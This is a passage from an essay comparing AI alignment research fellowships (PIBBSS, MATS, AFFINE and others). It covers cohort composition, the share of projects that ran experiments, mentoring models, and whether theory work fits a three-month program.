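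PIBBSS responded by asking more of its fellows. Nora and Dusan, who ran the second fellowship, write in *Retrospective* (2024) that the 18 fellows of 2023 submitted project reports at the start, middle and end, and presented at a public symposium. The fellows also lived and worked together in Prague for the last six weeks. On average, they had about three more years of research experience than the first cohort.

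Some fellows proved theorems. One mentor reported learning from a fellow that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent is reflectively stable if it wouldn't choose to change how it makes decisions, and dynamically consistent if it sticks to its earlier plans. The same fellow found exact conditions for the strong form. Another fellow, Martín Soto, looked for an algorithm that would decide by fixed policies without being disrupted by what it later learns. His algorithm had many of the properties he wanted but lacked some important ones, and he worked out which properties conflict. Someone else wrote most of a paper of more than 70 pages during the six weeks in Prague.

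Experienced people can get theoretical results in three months, and they may also need less supervision. A handful of the 2023 PIBBSS fellows had no mentor, and Nora and Dusan thought this worked well because they had allowed it only for fellows who met a high bar. One mentor said a project had gone about as well as it could, almost entirely because of the fellow. Needing less supervision would ease the shortage of theory mentors, but only for people who can already do research. The least experienced fellows had a harder time in 2022, and PIBBSS became less willing to admit people without graduate-level research experience.

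The third cohort, in London in 2024, was even more senior. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, derived new terms in singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how models learn. Magdalena Wache formalised a way to reason about causes at different levels of abstraction, and PIBBSS was impressed by how quickly she made it publishable. Six of the eight mentors who rated their project's outcome gave it at least 7 out of 10.

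### How much of PIBBSS became empirical

PIBBSS reported that its 2024 projects engaged more with current machine learning than its 2023 projects did. Its project lists give a rough idea of how far the program moved towards experiments.

| Year | Fellows | Clearly ran experiments on AI models | Including borderline cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 2023 | 18 | 4 | 7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 3 | 6 |

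The 2022 row uses PIBBSS's own category, which includes applied projects, so it may not be strictly comparable. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of clear cases rose only slightly, from 22 to 25 per cent, while the share including borderline cases rose from 39 to 50 per cent. With so few fellows, one project changes the 2024 figure by eight points.

The subjects changed more than the methods, and the program still did a good deal of theory. In 2023 about a third of the projects were about language models or how neural networks learn, and in 2024 about two thirds were. But Liokumovich's project on how models learn consisted of mathematics, and another fellow asked how one might look for consciousness in language models.

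In the discussion of *Why I funded PIBBSS*, Nora Ammann, the Nora of the 2023 retrospective, favoured having machine learning experiments make up about 10 to 15 per cent of a cohort, partly because she thought they improved it for everyone. Above 20 per cent, she would start to worry that PIBBSS was losing something essential. A mentor who worked on mainstream interpretability suggested 10 to 20 per cent, because experimenters get ideas from theorists and theorists hear about real systems. Three clear experimenters among 12 fellows make up 25 per cent, one person more than a 20 per cent limit allows.

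The fellowship lasted about three months every year, so a change in its length can't explain the move towards experiments. Its leaders had changed their minds about how heavily theory relies on feedback from real systems. The deadline may still have contributed indirectly. After the first cohort had too little to show by week 12, the organisers pressed for faster output, and experiments are often the easiest way to produce results quickly.

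Ryan Kidd gave PIBBSS $25,000 in 2024 largely because he wanted someone to support research that probably won't pay off but could be critical if things go badly, for example if AI systems can't be trusted to help with alignment. He estimated that about half of MATS's technical research was basic research, counting interpretability and evaluations as basic. He thought MATS had the better mix for a single program, but saw PIBBSS as a good complement because AI companies and MATS were already covering the more applied work and large funders had been moving away from agent foundations. He also admired PIBBSS's record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science.

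His main reservation was that PIBBSS might be turning towards mainstream interpretability. He thought this would be a mistake even if it brought in more money, because the field needs a home for "weird ideas". He gave only the minimum the project needed, so that other donors could judge its merits themselves.

Kidd thought agent foundations would be most useful if progress in AI stalls, or if governments halt work on superintelligence while weaker AI systems solve alignment. A commenter found the second situation the more persuasive reason for doing agent foundations, but pointed out that a moratorium would give people more time than they expected, so they could start the slow research then. Waiting might work for the research itself, but the commenter accepted that people might need expertise in agent foundations to oversee what the AI systems produced. That expertise takes years to acquire,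 so people who waited for a moratorium would not have it when the moratorium began.

### Ten weeks on a mentor's problem

MATS acknowledges that theory usually takes longer than experiments, but it hasn't given theorists a longer main phase. It looks for evidence, ideally in writing, that applicants can already do hard formal work. It says strong candidates have come from mathematics, theoretical computer science, physics, formal philosophy and economic theory.

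Most of the eight streams offered in autumn 2026 save time by starting from research the mentor has already done. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center choose a project with their mentor based on the centre's goals and their own preferences. They work in its offices, meet their mentor for one to three hours a week, and spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. This regular contact may help them notice a misunderstood definition much sooner than they would alone.

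Another stream builds on its mentors' discovery that the geometry of a language model's activations can represent the model's estimate of the process behind its text. The mentors teach the background in person early in the program. Fellows can choose their projects, but they start from an existing result and framework, with two mentors who know both well.

Abram Demski's stream on trust between learning processes has a much less settled question. He shows fellows his current research and hears what interests them. If they agree on a topic by week two, about eight weeks remain for the research. Each fellow gets one hour alone with him and two in a group every week, or roughly 30 hours over the program. He says a person's fit is roughly their philosophical skill multiplied by their mathematical skill. A good mathematician with no philosophy may prove theorems without knowing which ones matter,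 and ten weeks is too short to teach her how to tell.

The stream on how AI systems could prove their outputs correct is mainly theoretical, but it also reduces the risk by having researchers test their intuitions on leading AI models and on tiny ones they call "fruit-fly" models. An experiment can show within days that a conjecture is false, and it gives a fellow something to present if the proof doesn't work out. But experiments may displace the theory, because a fellow with half a proof and half an experiment in week eight will probably finish the experiment.

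Some streams don't give fellows a framework. The mentor of the stream on AI welfare and moral status wants applicants who already have ideas about the subject, and offers an hour online each week. The mentor of a stream on how groups of agents model, merge with and threaten one another requires no qualifications, and comes in about two days a week to talk. Both streams are largely conceptual, and a clear argument can count as finished work without a proof.

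The autumn cohort runs until December, so the closest evidence of what its theorists might produce is the proposals and open problems from summer 2025. Those are reasonable results for ten weeks, but most of the work remains to be done.

### A month with nothing to hand in

Mateusz Bagiński spent the summer of 2024 at PIBBSS on a conceptual project about what drives minds to achieve goals. He later created AFFINE, whose organisers think researchers still can't state the core problems of alignment properly. They say a program that demands results within months forces people to accept somebody's framing of the problem too early so that they can start solving it.

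AFFINE ran a seminar from 28 April to 28 May 2026. According to its *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, the aim was for promising newcomers to understand some large pieces of the alignment problem deeply, "rather than trying to produce novel research". The organisers didn't require much mathematics or knowledge of AI, but most of the 30 participants had a significant technical background.

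Participants did most of the teaching. They used an app to mark the topics they could explain, and others booked sessions with them. The organisers chose this approach because good mentors are scarce and because they thought that having a single mentor discourages people from developing a vision of their own. Explaining an idea also forces people to reorganise what they know, much as writing explainers did for the fellows at Dovetail. Nineteen mentors, including Demski and Richard Ngo, gave talks, workshops and advice. Some stayed for the whole month and others visited.

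At first, participants didn't believe that nobody would judge them on output. They tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted and do it. Eventually the organisers told them directly that they were there to work on ambitious theory, not anything they could make significant headway on in a month. This suggests that dropping the final poster isn't enough to remove the pressure to produce something. Participants may also have been thinking about the funders and employers who would judge them afterwards.

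In a survey, participants in AFFINE's seminar gave an average of 9.1 out of 10 for how strongly they would recommend it and 8.6 for its effect on their understanding of alignment. A month later, they were still in touch with about seven people they had met there. People may rate a free month in a Czech chateau with good company highly whether or not it improves their research. AFFINE puts little weight on the numbers. Its organisers most wanted participants to think freely, which they admit they can't measure, and the best evidence they could offer was the number of whiteboards participants had filled.

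A program that asks for no output avoids favouring quick projects, but a funder can't easily tell whether participants spent the month thinking deeply or just having pleasant conversations. The seminar's organisers listed too much scheduling and an initially unclear mission among their mistakes. They also hadn't planned for participants who wanted to work on governance, but these participants reported that the seminar was much more useful to them than governance events, and the organisers now want to invite more people like them.

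The organisers never thought a month would be enough. A private donor had already paid for the seminar when they published their original funding appeal, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, which sought money for another eleven months. They hoped to keep about ten participants for the full year and to choose them partly for how well they helped others learn. This criterion helps people doing theory, because someone with a slow problem can explain ideas as well as someone with a quick one. The organisers did not expect promising new research even by the end of that year. After the seminar, AFFINE scheduled a second one for January and was still seeking support for the longer fellowship.

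### Extending an agenda or starting one

Several of these programs move preparation out of the main research period. PIBBSS (2026) helps applicants to its winter fellowship develop a project proposal and find a mentor during the interviews, so fellows don't spend their first two weeks looking for a topic. Iliad recruits mathematicians, theoretical physicists and computer scientists, and its *Announcing* describes a month-long taught course and a separate three-month research fellowship, which people who do very well on the course may go on to join. Separating the two lets mentors see who is ready before they take anyone on, and lets people who already know the material skip the course.

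Preparation solves only part of the problem. The table again uses the staged version of the timing model, where the definition and the proof take an average of 15 weeks each. It adds the case where the mentor already has a good definition, and compares a newcomer with a theorist who needs only two weeks of preparation.

| Chance of a theorem by week 12 | Newcomer | Prepared theorist |
|---|---|---|
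| Has to find the definition first | 1% | 14% |
| Takes the definition from a mentor | 12% | 49% |

A month of study beforehand would raise the newcomer's chances to 6 and 33 per cent. So theory can be feasible in twelve weeks, but it works best for people who arrive prepared and continue work their mentor has begun.

This biases theorists towards extending existing agendas. For a prepared theorist with twelve weeks, working on her own definition is the better choice only if a theorem about it would be worth about 3.4 times as much as one about her mentor's. With a year, the threshold falls to 1.1 times. A director could fill a short program with theorists and still get very few new agendas, because most of the fellows would sensibly extend old ones. The figures, like the rest of the model, are invented, but the MATS streams and Dovetail's work on extending an existing theorem show the same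 tendency.

PIBBSS seems to have reached a similar conclusion. After its first summer, it suggested a separate program for people developing their own new directions, which it thought would probably need to last six months or more. It began hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024.

One way to start something new in three months is to bring most of it from another field. Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, already knew liability law far better than most people in AI safety. He used his PIBBSS fellowship in the summer of 2023 to work out how it could make AI developers pay for the risks they create, including risks too large to insure. Kidd later named this among the program's best results.

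Adam Shai's case took longer. With support from PIBBSS, he and his colleagues applied computational mechanics to neural networks. Ammann considers this a great example of a program helping an early idea mature, though she adds that their ideas were already fairly mature compared with others PIBBSS might take on. Shai is now one of two mentors of the MATS stream on the geometry of beliefs. Fellows there can extend the agenda in ten weeks, which would have been too short a time for him to start it.
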